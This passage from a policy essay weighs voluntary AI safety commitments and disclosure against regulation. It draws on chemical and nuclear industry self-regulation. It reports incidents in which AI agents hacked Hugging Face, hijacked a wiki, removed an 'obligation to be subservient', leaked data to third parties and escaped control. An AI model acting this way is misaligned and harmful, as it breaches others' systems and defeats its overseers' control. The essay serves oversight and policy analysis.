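The Midas Project reports that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME the company could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". If only the most cautious developer stops, less cautious ones may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, gave a second reason, that the old policy put pressure on the company's judgment. A developer that must stop when its model crosses a danger threshold has a strong reason to decide that the model has not crossed it. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had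 made unreasonable calls, but he thought the pressure was real.

Critics can reply that the promise was supposed to matter precisely when companies faced competition. The researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced their returns, however sincere the company was at the start.

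OpenAI also changed its policy in April 2025, allowing itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. In July 2026, a panel convened by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, and called this "moving the goalposts". Several of the seven reviewers are prominent critics of the industry, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Their opinions may have affected the grades, which ran from a C+ for Anthropic to failing marks for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, but anyone can check the finding about pause commitments by comparing the old policies with the new ones.

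Anthropic announced the change and gave its reasons. Its new policy relies more on disclosure, including regular public reports on risk, so in a narrow sense the company became more transparent while promising less. Guha and colleagues saw a similar danger in legislation, where disclosure can substitute for limits on what companies do. If a risk report concluded that a model was dangerous, readers would know, but Anthropic would no longer have promised to stop.

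### How the summer's incidents came out

The AI agent incidents of summer 2026 were a harder test of voluntary disclosure, because the news was bad and SB 53 mostly did not cover it. In July, Hugging Face revealed that someone had broken into its systems. A few days later, OpenAI said that its own models were responsible (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own*). The announcement was fast, but Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, reported calls for greater transparency and noted that the FBI would not comment.

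According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first understood the attack mainly as a security issue but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The later diagnosis is more worrying because better security alone would not fix the problem. An honest early report can still get the cause wrong, so a disclosure system should require corrections as well as set deadlines.

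OpenAI took until early September to confirm that its agents had hijacked a German wiki in May. It then promised a disclosure framework within weeks. Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the European code OpenAI had signed sets deadlines for reporting some kinds of incidents, but not this kind.

OpenAI kept that promise on September 16, when it described six more incidents in the first reports under the new framework, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). In one, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) adds that the company was introducing a process for reporting safety problems internally.

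On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that agents had transmitted training and evaluation data while using outside services. By then it had notified dozens of third parties and was still reviewing past activity, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). In October it disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose those two until months after they occurred, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

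A promise to disclose can shorten only the part of such a delay after the company notices the problem, and outsiders usually cannot tell how long that part was. They could if reports gave the dates of the incident, its discovery and the notification.

Evidence about what OpenAI's executives had known came from inside the company. Two employees had warned them months earlier that security around the models was inadequate, according to a New York Times report carried in The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. A company has little reason to disclose a warning it ignored, so voluntary disclosure is least likely to produce this kind of fact.

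Firings at OpenAI in the fall made depending on insiders look riskier. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded that AI companies alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argued that the firings are evidence against self-policing. He helps AI whistleblowers, so he is hardly neutral, but employees who fear for their jobs are less likely to contradict an official account.

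Public authorities added some information. Britain's AISI published its analysis of the July attack by Mythos 5 about three months later. California's attorney general obtained OpenAI's admission of more than 80 losses of control, whereas the company had described only ten incidents in its September and October batches. The two counts may use different definitions, so the difference does not prove that OpenAI concealed anything, but someone who read only the voluntary reports could have badly underestimated how often agents escaped control.

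### The chemical industry's experience

Chemical companies made similar promises after the Bhopal disaster. The American industry's trade association adopted a program called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, and its members agreed to follow codes on pollution, accident prevention and communication with local communities. In its early years the program did not require outside checks, and the association did not publicly punish members that ignored the codes.

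King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used the Toxics Release Inventory to follow about 3,600 plants from 1987 to 1996. Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, did not reduce their toxic releases faster than nonmembers, and may have improved more slowly. Companies that polluted heavily for their industry were also more likely to belong. Because the program had no penalties, a company could benefit from its reputation while doing little to reduce its own pollution.

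A later study with a different method, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), was even less favorable. It estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution by about 16%, with chemicals weighted by toxicity.

The same two researchers found a much better result for accidents, estimating in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) that membership reduced the likelihood of an accident by roughly 70%. Members may have taken the accident codes more seriously because an explosion can kill a company's own workers and stop production, whereas toxic emissions mostly harm its neighbors. If AI companies behave similarly, voluntary measures should work better against model theft, which would badly hurt the developer, than against harms that mainly affect other people.

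### When self-regulation works

Later research suggests that voluntary commitments work better when backed by penalties and outside scrutiny. Lenox and Nash (2003), in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection*, compared four trade associations' environmental programs and found that such programs tend to attract heavier polluters unless the association is willing to expel members that break the rules. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American companies that had promised to police their own compliance with environmental law. The companies were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them closely, but less likely to if they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment, perhaps because some had promised only to make the threat go away.

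The American nuclear industry is the usual example of successful self-regulation. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, power companies created an institute to inspect one another's plants. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how its confidential evaluations put pressure on weak operators, since another serious accident at any plant could have ruined the industry. The institute was also backed by a government regulator that could close plants. Its success is therefore better evidence for combining self-regulation with law than for replacing law with it, and it owed little to public disclosure.

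Frontier developers meet some of these conditions. They are few, they can understand one another's work, and a disaster at one company would damage the others. But the Joint Commitment has no announced penalty for breaking it, and no regulator in the United States watches developers as closely as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission watches reactors. Self-selection also seems to have worked differently than in the chemical industry. The first seven companies to sign the White House commitments averaged 69% on Wang and colleagues' test, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. In AI, the bigger problem may be that the most careless companies have little reason to join, rather than that careless companies join to look good.

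### The defense of voluntary transparency

The best argument for voluntary disclosure is that it came before SB 53 and gave the law its format. Companies can also start reporting a new kind of problem as soon as they recognize it. OpenAI wrote an incident framework within weeks of promising one, while California's legislature will need at least months to widen SB 53's definition of an incident.

Companies have also disclosed information that no American law required. For example, several let METR examine their internal models. Developers' own documents are the source of much of what the public knows about models that help with hacking, deceive their testers or escape their test environments. Critics of the industry, including ARI, rely on these documents too.

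Wang and colleagues found many of the promises poorly documented, but they still see advantages in a voluntary approach. It lets companies try different methods, pursue goals other than minimizing legal risk, and use the same approach in countries with different laws.

In a survey by Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, 49% of policymakers said that current transparency practices met their needs very well, compared with 28% of ordinary users. But the sample included only 56 policymakers and policy advisers, many of whom the researchers recruited through personal contacts. The survey also asked about generative AI in general, so the answers are weak evidence of whether officials can see catastrophic risks coming.

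Voluntary disclosure has the advantages of speed and flexibility, but how much the public learns depends on the company. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". Anthropic and OpenAI have published far more about their models' dangers than most of their competitors, and much of what the public knows about frontier risk concerns those two companies. xAI, which scored 14 on the index, could be running safer models than either of them or much more dangerous ones, and for most of the period before SB 53 outsiders had little way to find out.
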